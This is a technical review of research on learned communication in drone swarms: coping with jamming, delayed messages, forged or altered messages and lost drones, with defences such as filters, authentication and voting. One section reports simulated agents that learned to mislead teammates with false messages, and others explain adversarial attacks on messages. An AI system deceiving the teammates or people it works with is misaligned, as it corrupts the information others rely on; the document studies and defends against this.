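In HearSee, one agent observes the target but not its own coordinates, and the other observes the coordinates but not the target. Without messages, the return fell to −102.6 with the standard predictor and was −37.5 with the weighted one. In the two SpreadXY tasks, weighting removed 30 to 42 percent of the loss. The weighted predictor was also trained on batches of 10 instead of 32, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference.

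The HearSee result without messages is puzzling because a model of movement cannot locate a target that no message has ever described. The agents must either start with some information or have learned behavior that works reasonably well wherever the target is.

### Why do some tasks collapse?

HearSee and the SpreadXY tasks split essential information between agents, so no agent can work out where to go on its own. The listener in SpeakerListener performs only slightly worse without the shared observations, probably because it still receives the speaker's signal directly.

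The SpreadBlindfold result is harder to interpret. Its three agents observe their own state but not their teammates' positions, yet their return barely changed without messages. Both predictors may have worked well, or the agents may have learned a fixed division of the landmarks and never needed the messages, like the drones in the road example that always flew to the same targets. A comparison with agents trained without communication would help distinguish these explanations.

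Lost messages also do less harm when the information in them changes slowly. A stationary landmark's position has to get through only once, and at 20 percent delivery the chance of losing ten independent messages in a row is about 11 percent. This may explain why the standard predictor did so much better in HearSee with 20 percent delivery than with none. By contrast, an opponent's position soon goes out of date, so it has to be sent regularly.

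The StarCraft results suggest that a team's margin for error also affects how well it copes with lost messages. Hu and colleagues classify both the eight-unit battle and the battle of five against six as requiring strong cooperation. When the networks skipped lost messages, the eight-unit team kept 91 percent of its original win rate, while the five-unit team kept only 22 percent. The five-unit team had less room for mistakes because it was outnumbered, and it won only 39.3 percent of its battles even with perfect links.

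### When a prediction is worse than a gap

Predicted messages can mislead a policy, just as old ones can. Hu and colleagues also tried replacing lost messages with forecasts from the internal model that their agents had already learned. This did worse than skipping the lost messages in all five battle scenarios, and worse than discarding every message in four. In the five-against-six scenario, the team using these forecasts won none of its 1,000 battles. MARO's predictor won 0.8 percent of battles in that scenario, compared with 8.8 percent for skipping, but it did much better than skipping in the corridor scenario (41.6 against 13.5 percent).

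The Herald method is designed to limit the damage from lost or late messages. It records which messages arrived and how many steps have passed since each teammate's last one. A recurrent network uses this history and the messages that did arrive to predict the missing ones. Herald also gives each prediction a confidence score, and the policy's communication network gives less weight to predictions with low scores.

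Herald first learns from recordings of the team operating with perfect links. The software deletes messages from these recordings to simulate loss. Herald then trains while running inside the team during battles with message loss, because its errors lead the team into situations that the recordings don't contain. The policy stays unchanged throughout.

With 90 percent of messages lost, Herald won 30.1 percent of the battles of five against six and 52.5 percent in the corridor. Across all five battles it kept 92.1 percent of the win rate with perfect links, compared with 76.7 percent for MATCH, the next best method. The comparison somewhat favours Herald, because MARO and MATCH normally train together with the policy but here had to work with a fixed one. Hu and colleagues also trained the policies with these predictors for 10,000 steps, and win rates fell to 1 percent or less.

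### Correcting for delay

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes an earlier method for handling delay, DACOM, in which agents learn how long to wait for one another's messages. Waiting leaves a drone less time to act, and it doesn't help if jamming has destroyed the message.

Fu and colleagues' method instead uses a network, the *compensator*, to estimate the present from old information. They built two versions. Echo advances the outdated parts of an observation one step at a time. If three parts are zero, one and three steps old, they are zero, zero and two steps old after one pass, and all are current after three. Flash makes the whole correction at once. In one test with a six-step delay, Flash took about 0.004 seconds and Echo about 0.02, but Echo generally coped better with long delays.

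The simulator holds the true current observation, so the compensator can learn by comparing its estimate with the correct answer. Training also includes three aids for the policy:

- The critic receives the current state of the simulation, without delay.
- The policy starts with current observations, and the software gradually replaces them with delayed or compensated ones.
- A teacher policy that has trained with short delays guides the new policy's choices.

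The win rates for five units against six, in percent, help to separate the contributions of these parts:

| Training | No delay | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without delays | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With delays, no aids | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| With delays, informed critic and gradual replacement | 58.1 | 80.2 | 57.2 | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| The same two aids plus Echo | 81.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 58.4 | 44.7 |
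| Echo, informed critic, teacher and past observations | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 65.2 | 51.8 |

The most complete method restored the win rate to its undelayed level when messages were two steps late, but the two training aids reached 80.2 percent at that delay without any compensator. Echo helped most clearly at longer delays and when messages arrived on time. When Fu and colleagues added past observations to Echo without the teacher, the win rate at a two-step delay fell from 78.4 to 65.2 percent. In harder battles of six units against eight, the most complete method won 89.3 percent of the time at a two-step delay but only 19.5 percent at six steps.

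The compensator receives the delay of each part of the observation as an input. On a real drone, this requires timestamps and synchronized clocks. Without them, the receiving drone can't tell how old a message is.

The filter of Mednikov and Gal also needs timestamps, but it works with an existing policy and requires no retraining of that policy. A recurrent network first learns how teammates move from recordings without delay. The filter then keeps an estimate for each teammate. Suppose a message arrives four steps late:

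1. The filter returns to its estimate for the moment when the teammate sent the message.
2. It combines that estimate with the message, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. This is the principle of the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects.
3. It uses the recurrent network to predict the next four steps and passes the result to the policy.

If no message arrives, the filter keeps predicting from its last confirmed estimate. It stores that estimate separately, so errors from a long run of predictions don't affect the next correction.

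Mednikov and Gal tested the filter in six simulated environments with random delays. It helped most in a walking task in which several agents control parts of one two-legged body. Without the filter, the policy failed at the shortest delays, but with it the body kept walking over a much wider range of delays. A simpler filter that assumed steady movement failed in this task, but performed about as well as the learned filter in a task with simple motion. In the two tasks that Fu and colleagues also used, the learned filter's results were comparable to theirs. Its predictions were least accurate in these tasks, because an agent's next decision depends on more than its movement.

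### Continuing with the last plan

In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026), each simulated robot senses only its nearest neighbour and learns about the others through messages. Its network produces a short sequence of speeds and turns rather than a single action. The robot carries out the first action, then revises the rest using its next observation and any new messages. If communication stops, it can continue with the sequence it has already planned.

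The policy was trained by imitating an expert with access to the states of all the robots. With full communication, four robots succeeded in 97 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for a version without communication. Koirala and Campbell then switched off all messages for 50, 75 or 95 percent of time steps, with 50 runs at each level. They report that success declined smoothly. In their example runs, all four robots reached their goals at 50 and 75 percent, but only one did at 95 percent.

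If silent steps occur at random, the average silence lasts two steps at 50 percent dropout, four at 75 percent and 20 at 95 percent. A short plan can probably cover four steps but not 20. An unbroken blackout lasting 75 percent of a mission could therefore be far more damaging than the same amount of silence spread over short gaps.

Koirala and Campbell attribute this tolerance to how the policy plans during use, since training included no dropout. But one part of the training objective required the network to produce the expert's actions from its own observation and a marker for "no communication". Without that part, success fell from 97 to 87 percent even with full communication. The network had therefore been trained to act without messages, though not with the pattern of interruptions used in the dropout test.

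### How far do the tests reach?

Most of these experiments use small teams. Kafadar and colleagues tested at most four agents, Koirala and Campbell used four in their dropout tests, and Hu and colleagues used between three and eight. Larger groups may face longer delays and more complicated decisions. *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (2024) notes that robots in a denser team communicate with more neighbours, which generally increases delay. At twice its training density, the paper's controller remained safe under one delay setting but became less safe under two others.

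*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) is an exception. It simulates teams of 20 to 100 robots at loss rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent. Each policy was tested at the same loss rate it was trained on, so the tests don't measure how it responds to unexpected loss. A safety system could also override the robots' actions, so crediting the policy with avoiding collisions requires checking how often that system intervened.

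Most of the studies also drop messages independently of one another. A predictor that works when it receives a correction every few steps may fail when a burst of jamming forces it to rely on its own output for much longer.

In *AC-MASAC*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated leader drone and up to five followers with ideal communication. They report that the group stayed coordinated at 10 to 20 percent message loss and that formation accuracy then declined gradually. They describe this result only qualitatively, without success rates, collision counts or a comparison with another method. They attribute it to a part of the network that gives teammates different weights, but didn't repeat the loss test without that part.

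Tests on physical robots have involved milder communication problems than the simulations. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Multi-Robot Problems* (2024) used the Robotarium, a laboratory arena for small wheeled robots. Each message had a 10 percent chance of arriving one to ten time steps late, a delay of at most a third of a second, so the average delay across all messages was less than 0.02 seconds. In the arena's simulator, the policy performed as well with these delays as with perfect communication. It then controlled the real robots under the same kind of imperfect communication.

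*A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies* (2021) measured message delays on a real network and ran its policy on physical robots. In one experiment, the communication range varied randomly around the two metres used in training. Koirala and Campbell also transferred their policy to four wheeled robots, which swapped places diagonally, but they report no dropout in that test.

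*LEARN* (2025) tested a navigation policy for eight very small quadrotors that exchanged positions and velocities less often than usual. The success rate stayed above 95 percent when they flew in straight lines and above 85 percent when they swapped places. Less frequent updates resemble a slow but regular link more than a jammed one, because the next message still arrives on schedule.

*Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) trains policies in a rough network simulator, varying its settings at random to prepare them for real networks. The range of those settings matters because a policy may fail on a network that behaves differently from those used in training.

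## What can an enemy achieve by altering or forging messages?

Methods that fill in lost messages or correct late ones usually assume that every message that arrives is genuine. An enemy can break this assumption by changing a message in transit, injecting a message that no member of the swarm sent, or sending false messages from one of the swarm's drones after capturing it or taking over its software.

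### What encryption and authentication stop

Encryption scrambles a message so that only holders of a secret key can read it. Authentication shows who sent it. The sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a key, and the receiver discards the message if the code doesn't match. Without the key, an enemy cannot change a message unnoticed or inject a new one. The enemy could still record a genuine message and resend it later, so the code must also be calculated from a counter or the time of sending. A message that fails the check counts as lost, and the swarm already has to cope with lost messages under jamming.

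A compromised drone holds valid keys, so its false messages pass authentication. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that even advanced encryption doesn't help if an attacker hacks a drone and alters its messages before it sends them.

*What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) calculates how much a network can still learn when some members lie in messages with valid signatures. Each member makes noisy observations that bear on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is present in an area. Up to $f$ members may lie, and one honest member has to decide the answer. If all members can communicate directly, the liars can deprive that member of the evidence of $2f$ members. Suppose $f$ members report observations that point to a vehicle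 and $f$ others report observations that point to an empty area. Either group could be the liars, so the deciding member can't safely use evidence from either.

In a swarm of ten drones with equally good sensors and up to two liars, the receiver can therefore rely on evidence from only six, including itself. It needs about 1.7 times as many observations from each drone to reach the same very low error rate as with ten honest drones. If messages must pass through relays, liars can also cut off honest drones behind them. No communication protocol can do better in the worst case, where the liars know the true answer and everything the honest drones observed, though real liars will usually know less.

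### Agents that learned to deceive

A network can learn to send false messages even if its reward has no term for deception. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained simulated teams that shared their observations through learned messages. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward, and kept the other members' policies fixed.

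In one task, six agents earned rewards by visiting parts of an area that no agent had visited before. The selfish agent scored 45.5 when it couldn't send messages and 103.7 when it could, while its teammates' average fell from 58.6 to 45.6. In another task, 16 agents had to reach separate goals without blocking one another. The teammates averaged 29.1 in a fully cooperative team, 28.0 with a silent selfish agent and 8.9 with one that sent messages. Almost all the damage in this task therefore came from the messages. A second network, trained to decode the messages, showed that the selfish agent misrepresented its observations.

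Deception gave the selfish agent no advantage when it didn't have to compete with the others. It also stopped working once the teammates resumed training alongside the selfish agent. In the task with separate goals, the teammates' average score recovered to 27.1 and the selfish agent's fell to 5.6. A swarm that first encounters a deceptive sender in combat has no chance to retrain in this way.

### Why small changes to a message can work

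A receiver can check a message whose meaning engineers have defined. For example, it can reject a position report that puts a teammate two kilometres from where that teammate was a second earlier. It cannot check learned messages this way, because their values have no agreed meaning. Hu and colleagues add that a false message can do lasting harm, because it distorts the receiver's record of past communication and so affects how it interprets later messages.

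A small change to a message can be enough. Suppose a network decides between left and right by adding up 32 message values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value by 0.1 in whichever direction favours "left", which shifts the total by 32 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.6. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by only about 0.28. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but in a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and can still calculate which small changes affect its output most.

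In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect of altered messages on simulated groups of vehicles that detect objects together. Each vehicle broadcasts values from the middle layers of its vision network, and the receiver combines them. One attacker changed its message so slightly that it looked the same as the original when drawn as an image. Random changes of the same size had no effect on detection. The table gives detection accuracy, from 0 to 100, when the receiver averages the messages and when it takes their median, which limits the influence of extreme values.

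| Vehicles, including the attacker | Average, no attack | Average, attack | Median, no attack | Median, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

The attack weakened as the number of honest vehicles grew, because each message then had less influence on the combined result. Adding attackers strengthened it. With three attackers among six vehicles, accuracy under averaging fell to 51.6 when they worked separately and 35.1 when they coordinated. The experiment measured only object detection, so it doesn't show how much worse the vehicles would have driven.

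### Which message is the weakest link?

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studied attacks on the messages that control movement. The researchers work at the University of Adelaide and DST Group, Australia's defence science agency. They assumed a white-box attacker who can alter some of the messages that one victim receives at each attacked step. The tasks were simple simulated games: meeting at a location, catching prey, and driving through crossings without colliding.

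An attack can change the victim's action without hurting the team, because two actions are often about equally good and such close decisions are the easiest to change. In the largest traffic game, which had up to 20 vehicles, one older attack changed the victim's action every time it struck. When it struck in about half of the time steps, the average number of collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.16. At the same attack rate, a new attack that pushed the victim towards its lowest-rated action changed the action 99 percent of the time and caused 18 collisions.

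The new method estimates how strongly each incoming message influences the victim's decision and alters the most influential ones. It uses the same estimates to choose the victim and the moment of attack. Standen and colleagues tested 30 scenarios, covering five games, two forms of communication and three attack rates. Their methods made attacks more effective in half of the scenarios. In 29 of the 30, choosing messages by influence worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better.

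Some attacks helped the team. In the meeting game, attacks on about a quarter of the time steps raised the average reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. Standen and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, which left the team with behaviour that a disturbance could improve. An attack that relies on the victim's ratings of its actions fails when those ratings are wrong.

The form of the messages mattered more than the choice of attack. When agents shared their raw observations, the most damaging attack caused an average of 22 collisions in the largest traffic game. When they used a learned code called RIAL, the highest average was 0.67. A RIAL message in this experiment consisted of two values, each either 1 or −1. The attack could move a message by a distance of at most 1, but valid messages were at least 2 apart, so it could never turn one valid message into another.

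This suggests replacing any invalid message with the nearest valid one, a simple defence that Standen and colleagues propose but didn't test. With this code, the defence would undo every change smaller than 1, so the attacker would have to substitute a whole message. A small vocabulary therefore makes learned messages hard to alter subtly, although it's still hard to check whether they are true. The codes in Hu and colleagues' system have far more possible values, which gives an attacker more false messages to choose from.

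### Filters and cross-checks

A filter estimates whether each message is genuine and reduces the influence of suspicious ones. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes a filter that uses the overlap between the areas nearby agents observe. It learns how similar messages from nearby positions should be. Each agent compares its neighbours' messages with one another and with its own observations, and gives each neighbour a confidence weight.

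They tested the consistency filter on six agents that had to jointly classify what they observed. Without a filter, an attacker cut accuracy from 75.0 to 50.2 percent. With the filter, accuracy was 75.2 percent under the same attack. When an attacker kept its messages within the normal range, accuracy was 56.3 percent with a simpler filter that rejected only unusually large values, and 73.5 percent with the consistency filter. The most effective attacker against the consistency filter had trained against it and reduced accuracy to 63.5 percent.

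Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably catch every false sender while leaving honest teams almost unaffected, because a capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. But this disguise also limits the harm the messages can do. In a second task, where agents explored an area, a selfish agent trained against the filter reduced the team's coverage to 80 percent of a cooperative team's level. Without a filter, a selfish agent reduced it to 64 percent.

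Other cross-checks use information that the sender can't easily control. Mitchell and colleagues mention earlier defences that compare a sender's reported position with the strength of its radio signal in different directions. Such a check can expose a false position, but not a false report about a target that only the sender has observed.

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, built a filter that detects suspicious messages and tries to reconstruct the originals. They tested it with three simulated agents that had to catch prey. A learned attack from one agent cut the team's return by 40 percent in one version of the task and 33 percent in another, and the filter restored it almost completely. After the attacker retrained against the finished filter, the return fell by about 30 and 20 percent. To reduce this weakness, they trained a range of filters against a range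 of attackers. The expected return against the attackers rose from 40.7 to 41.8 in the first version and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the second.

The filter learned from examples labelled as genuine or false. A simulator can provide these labels, but combat recordings lack them unless someone later establishes which drones were compromised.

Herald, a method by Hu and colleagues for predicting lost messages, also checks the messages that arrive. It compares each one with the sender's expected behaviour and then with messages from other teammates, and replaces any it rejects with its own prediction. Hu and colleagues report that the method withstands several types of manipulation, but they note that heavy message loss leaves a receiver with little genuine information for comparison. Jamming can therefore make deception easier.

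### Practice with false messages

Adversarial training exposes the policy to attacks while it learns. In tests by Tu and colleagues with four vehicles, one of them an attacker, training against a single attacker raised accuracy under attack from 52.3 to 90.0. The same network scored 75.3 against three attackers, while a network trained against three scored 88.5.

In Sun and colleagues' tasks, however, agents that had practised against two learned attackers were no more robust than agents with ordinary training. The results probably differ because Tu and colleagues limited attackers to small changes, whereas Sun and colleagues let them replace a message with anything, which leaves far more possibilities than training can cover.

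### Voting with a guarantee

Sun and colleagues' own defence, *Ablated Message Ensemble*, has a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain, provided there are few enough of them. The policy trains with a small random selection of $k$ messages at each step. In use, the drone runs the policy once for every possible selection of $k$ messages. It then takes the most common action if it is choosing from a list, or the median if the action is a number, such as a speed.

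Suppose a drone receives messages from nine teammates, works out a speed from each of the 36 possible pairs of messages, and flies at the median speed. If two senders are false, 21 pairs contain only honest messages and 15 contain at least one false message. Suppose every honest pair gives a speed between 10 and 12 metres a second, and the attackers make every other pair give 40. When the speeds are sorted from lowest to highest, the middle two are the 18th and 19th. Both come from honest pairs, so the drone flies at between 10 and 12 metres a second.

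With three false senders, only 15 pairs are honest. The 18th and 19th speeds are now both 40, and the attackers control the result. In general, if $n$ messages arrive and $C$ are false, the guarantee for numerical actions requires more than half the selections to be honest:

$$\binom{n-C}{k}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

Smaller selections tolerate more false senders but give the policy less information for each decision. For nine messages:

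| Messages per selection | Possible selections | Honest selections with 1, 2, 3 and 4 false senders | False senders tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 28, 21, 15, 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 56, 35, 20, 10 | 1 |

When the action is chosen from a list, the winning action needs more votes than there are selections containing a false message. With pairs and two false senders, it needs at least 16 of the 36 votes, so at least one vote must come from a pair with no false message.

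Sun and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, one with nine agents collecting food and one with ten agents managing stocks of goods. The method used pairs of messages, and the attackers learned which messages did the most harm. With one or two false senders, the reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer held, but the agents still did better than agents given ordinary or adversarial training. Under strong attacks, agents without the voting defence sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated.

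The guarantee is only that a numerical action stays within the range that honest messages would produce, and an action in the middle of that range can still be bad. If some honest pairs lead the drone to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median may steer it straight into the obstacle.

Voting also requires honest messages to overlap in content. Each sender appears in only eight of the 36 pairs, so if only one drone detects a threat, the other 28 pairs can outvote it. Voting is therefore least able to protect the tasks that suffered most from lost messages, in which each agent held information that no other had.

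Jamming can break the guarantee even if the enemy captures no more drones. Suppose two of nine senders are false and jamming blocks two of the seven honest messages. The seven remaining messages form 21 pairs, and only ten of these, fewer than half, contain two honest messages. A policy that votes on pairs would have to switch to voting on single messages, which tolerates two false senders among seven.

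The computation also grows with the swarm. Nine messages require 36 runs of the network at each step, and 49 would require 1,176. Sun and colleagues offer a version that uses a random sample of the selections, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

Authentication remains necessary because voting limits the number of false senders only if each drone has one vote. Without authentication, an enemy could invent enough senders to win the vote.

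### Could an enemy carry out these attacks?

White-box attacks require access to the victim's network. An enemy might recover it from a crashed drone, and one drone could be enough if every drone runs the same network. Xue and colleagues still consider white-box attacks too idealistic for many realistic situations. Their attacker doesn't need the network's internal values, but it learns through repeated attempts, with the team's losses as its reward, so an enemy would need a good copy of the swarm to practise on.

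Tu and colleagues tested an attacker who has to build a substitute for the victim's network. With two vehicles, message changes designed on the substitute reduced accuracy only from 82.2 to 81.3, even though the substitute had the same structure and training data as the original. Two networks can do the same job with completely different internal codes. When the attacker could also listen to the victims' messages and train the substitute to imitate them, accuracy fell to 72.5. Encryption therefore helps even against an enemy who can send false messages, because it stops the enemy from reading the real messages needed to design them.

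Cruder attacks need much less knowledge. An enemy using a captured drone isn't limited to small changes, and Sun and colleagues found that even random messages within the valid range could sharply reduce the reward of undefended agents. But random messages are also the easiest for a filter to recognise, and the attack works only while the enemy can use a compromised drone or its keys and the swarm still accepts them. None of these experiments involved real drones in flight, so they don't show how often an enemy could manage this.

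An enemy may be able to make a swarm share false information without capturing any drones. False satellite navigation signals over a wide area could make most of the drones report wrong positions in validly signed messages. Voting among the drones wouldn't correct this, because most of the reports would be wrong.

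## What happens when drones are destroyed, break down or act erratically?

Jamming and false messages affect what drones know about one another. Losing a drone also leaves part of the mission undone, and the survivors have to take over that work while their policy networks are missing the lost drone's data. A drone that malfunctions but keeps flying causes a different problem, because its teammates still rely on it.

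### Why a missing teammate can confuse the survivors

When a drone crashes, the software still has to fill that drone's slot in the network's inputs, as it does when a message is lost. A network trained only with full teams can treat a fixed value such as −1 as a real position, like the zero in the road example. If the software keeps the last known position instead, the surviving drones stay away from that position and leave the work near it undone.

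Simulators can also wrongly let destroyed agents keep influencing the others. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) points out that a destroyed agent can no longer herd or threaten other agents, so a combat model has to remove its influence when it removes the agent.

Even when the remaining drones receive correct inputs, they may not take over a missing drone's work. Suppose five drones have learned to search five strips of land, one each. No drone had to search a second strip in training, so none learned to. If one drone is lost, the other four may finish their own strips and leave the fifth unsearched.

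*Masked attention* solves the input problem. The same small network turns each teammate's position into a list of numbers, $h_j$. An attention layer then combines these lists, giving more weight to the more relevant teammates, and the results are averaged into one list of fixed length, $z$:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{b_j\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k b_k\,e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad h'_i=\sum_j w_{ij}h_j,\qquad z=\frac{\sum_i b_i h'_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

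Here $s_{ij}$ is a learned score for how relevant teammate $j$ is to teammate $i$. The mask $b_j$ is 1 for a real teammate and 0 for an empty slot, so an empty slot doesn't affect the result. If three teammates have the values 2, 4 and 6, their simple average is 4. If the third drone crashes, the masked average is 3, whereas writing −1 in its slot would give 1.67.

### Practice with different team sizes

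Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler tested this design on simulated drones that collect data from ground sensors (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, 2026). Each mission had one to eight drones and up to 36 sensors. A drone collected a sensor's data by flying within 20 metres of it. The team earned 10 points for each sensor and lost a fraction of a point in each step without a collection. Every drone ran the same policy, whose inputs included the 12 nearest uncollected sensors and the seven nearest teammates.

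To simulate attrition, the software removed each active drone with a fixed probability after every step, but always left at least one. Lamenza and colleagues trained three policies with different failure probabilities and tested each on 2,000 missions per setting. The table shows the percentage of missions in which the drones collected data from every sensor within 500 seconds.

| Failure probability in training | Tested without failures | Tested at 0.0005 per step | Tested at 0.002 per step |
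|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60 | 99.60 | 99.66 |
| 0.0005 | 99.09 | 99.09 | 98.92 |
| 0.002 | 99.60 | 99.60 | 99.60 |

Failures during the mission made almost no difference, even for the policy trained without them. Training with failures gave no consistent benefit. In missions without failures, the policy trained at a failure rate of 0.0005 was the slowest, averaging 36 seconds, compared with 33 for the policy trained at 0.002 and 31 for the one trained without failures.

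Practice with failures was unnecessary, probably because these policies act only on the current positions of drones and uncollected sensors. When a team of six loses a drone, the survivors face much the same situation as a team of five partway through its mission, which training had already covered.

These failure rates were also fairly mild. If each simulated step lasts one second, a team of eight that finishes in 25 seconds would lose a drone in only about a third of its missions at the highest rate. A second, harder test started with five drones and raised the failure probability to as high as 1, where four of the five disappear after the first step and the last one has to do nearly everything alone. A policy trained with one to eight drones kept a high success rate throughout, but the success rate of a policy trained only with five fell sharply as failures became more likely.

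Both of those policies used masked attention, so masking wasn't enough to prevent the drop. It also wasn't essential for working with different team sizes. A standard network with −1 in its empty slots also reached nearly 100 percent success in missions without failures, because it had trained with different team sizes and learned that −1 marked an empty slot. Masking mainly made learning faster. The masked policy first held a success rate of at least 90 percent after 5.3 million training steps, compared with 9.8 million for the standard network. It also finished missions 7.2 seconds sooner on average, although its success rate with a single drone was 6.5 percentage points lower.

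Training with varied team sizes can still give small teams too little practice, because each drone produces one training example per step. If team sizes from one to eight are equally common and missions last equally long, only one example in 36 comes from a drone working alone. Lamenza and colleagues therefore chose a team of $N$ drones with a probability proportional to $1/N$, so that 37 percent of missions had one drone and 5 percent had eight. This raised the success rate by 3 percentage points on average and by 9.7 points for single drones. Small teams matter most for attrition because they are what remains after heavy losses. In the group's earlier work, policies trained in large teams performed poorly in smaller ones, while policies moved to larger teams still worked but took longer.

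But the results for small teams are uneven. In a separate test without failures, two drones took longer on average (149 seconds) than one (119) or three (85), with failed missions counted as 500 seconds. Three drones took only 47 seconds when each could observe just its nearest teammate, which suggests that the policy had not learned to make good use of information about a small team. These times are much longer than those in the failure tests, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

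Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the small differences between the rows of the table may be due to chance. Their drones can change speed and direction instantly, and communication always works. Most importantly for combat, every survivor learns of a loss immediately.

### Destroyed or jammed?

When a drone is destroyed, the only sign its teammates get is that its messages stop, which also happens when its radio link is jammed. The right response depends on the cause. The survivors should take over a destroyed drone's work, but if they do so while the drone is still flying, two drones will do the same job.

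Drones that quickly assume a silent teammate has been destroyed will often be wrong, but waiting longer leaves the work of a destroyed teammate undone. On the bursty link described earlier, outages last two seconds on average, and one of at least two seconds begins about every 21 seconds. If the enemy destroys a given drone after ten minutes on average, outages cause about 97 percent of the silences that reach two seconds, but only about a third of those that reach ten. In ten seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 150 metres.

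A drone can use the pattern of silence to help judge why it has stopped hearing from teammates. If one teammate falls silent while messages from that teammate's neighbours still arrive, the silent drone has probably been lost. If all teammates fall silent at once, jamming at the drone's own receiver is more likely. When a swarm splits, a surviving drone can't easily tell whether the other half is out of contact or destroyed.

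*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) describes hand-written rules for a swarm that can't tell whether a silent drone has been destroyed or only jammed. Simulated drones had to form a picture, and each one repeatedly broadcast a claim to its position. Neighbours passed the claims on, so one broken link didn't erase them. If a drone stopped renewing its claim, the claim lost half its strength in each fixed interval and expired after about seven intervals, when less than 1 percent remained. Another drone could then take the position. If the original drone was still flying, the two compared claims once they were back in contact, and one gave up the position. Mistaking a jammed drone for a destroyed one therefore only left two drones claiming the same position temporarily. At normal difficulty, the swarm restored the picture in 96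 to 100 percent of runs after half its members disappeared without warning.

A learned policy could receive similar information if its inputs included the time since each teammate's last message, but it would have to train with both drone losses and communication outages to learn to distinguish them. In *Multi-source Plume Tracing via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Alarcon Granadeno, Chambers and Cleland-Huang (2025) trained drones to find sources of air pollution using the whole team's observations, and assumed reliable radio contact. According to Lamenza and colleagues, a later version of that study tests both permanent drone losses and communication blackouts. Its training varies the number of drones between missions but doesn't remove any during a mission.

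### Clustered and targeted losses

Experiments usually remove drones at random and independently. If each of eight drones has a 25 percent chance of being lost, the team loses two on average and six or more in only 0.4 percent of missions. If instead the drones fly close together, and an air defence weapon destroys six of them in a third of missions and none in the rest, the average is still two, but losses of six or more are about 80 times as common.

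*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure that affects one member of a swarm of identical vehicles is likely to affect the others in the same way. If all the drones run the same policy, an enemy who finds a situation that makes one crash may be able to use it against the rest. Mixing different types of drones reduces this risk but can create members that the swarm can't easily replace. One of the paper's examples is a high-flying aircraft that relays messages for a group of small quadcopters.

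Even identical drones can differ in importance because of where they are. Suppose seven drones fly in a line and each can communicate directly only with its neighbours. Losing a drone at the end leaves the other six connected, but losing the middle one splits them into two groups of three and cuts contact between nine of the 15 pairs of surviving drones. A random loss cuts off five pairs on average, so an enemy who can pick the middle drone does almost twice as much damage to the network.

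*Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to reconnect a swarm after one event destroys many drones and splits the survivors into separate groups. A survivor has to move towards some drones to restore contact and away from others to avoid collisions, so the network processes attraction and repulsion separately. Its inputs cover only a limited number of nearby drones, which keeps them similar in swarms of different sizes. A reward for reconnecting the groups gives little guidance until they reconnect, so Lin and colleagues ran several existing methods on many patterns of damage, kept the fastest successful solution for each, and also rewarded the policy for behaving similarly.

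The policy was trained with 20 drones and then worked in simulated swarms of up to 500 without further training. In tests with 50 damaged swarms per setting, it reconnected the survivors in 24.1 percent less time on average than the best alternative. However, the survivors in these tests had the last positions of nearby destroyed drones and a shared reference point from before the attack, no more drones were lost during the recovery, and every link within radio range worked. In combat, the attack could continue while the swarm tries to reconnect, and jamming could keep the groups disconnected even within normal radio range.

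In simulated combat training, losses depend on the enemy's actions and may be light. In the main combat scenario of *UC-PSRO* (2026), a study of policies for opposing swarms, an average of 84 to 90 percent of the drones were still flying at the end, even when many messages were lost. Such training may rarely expose a policy to losing half its team.

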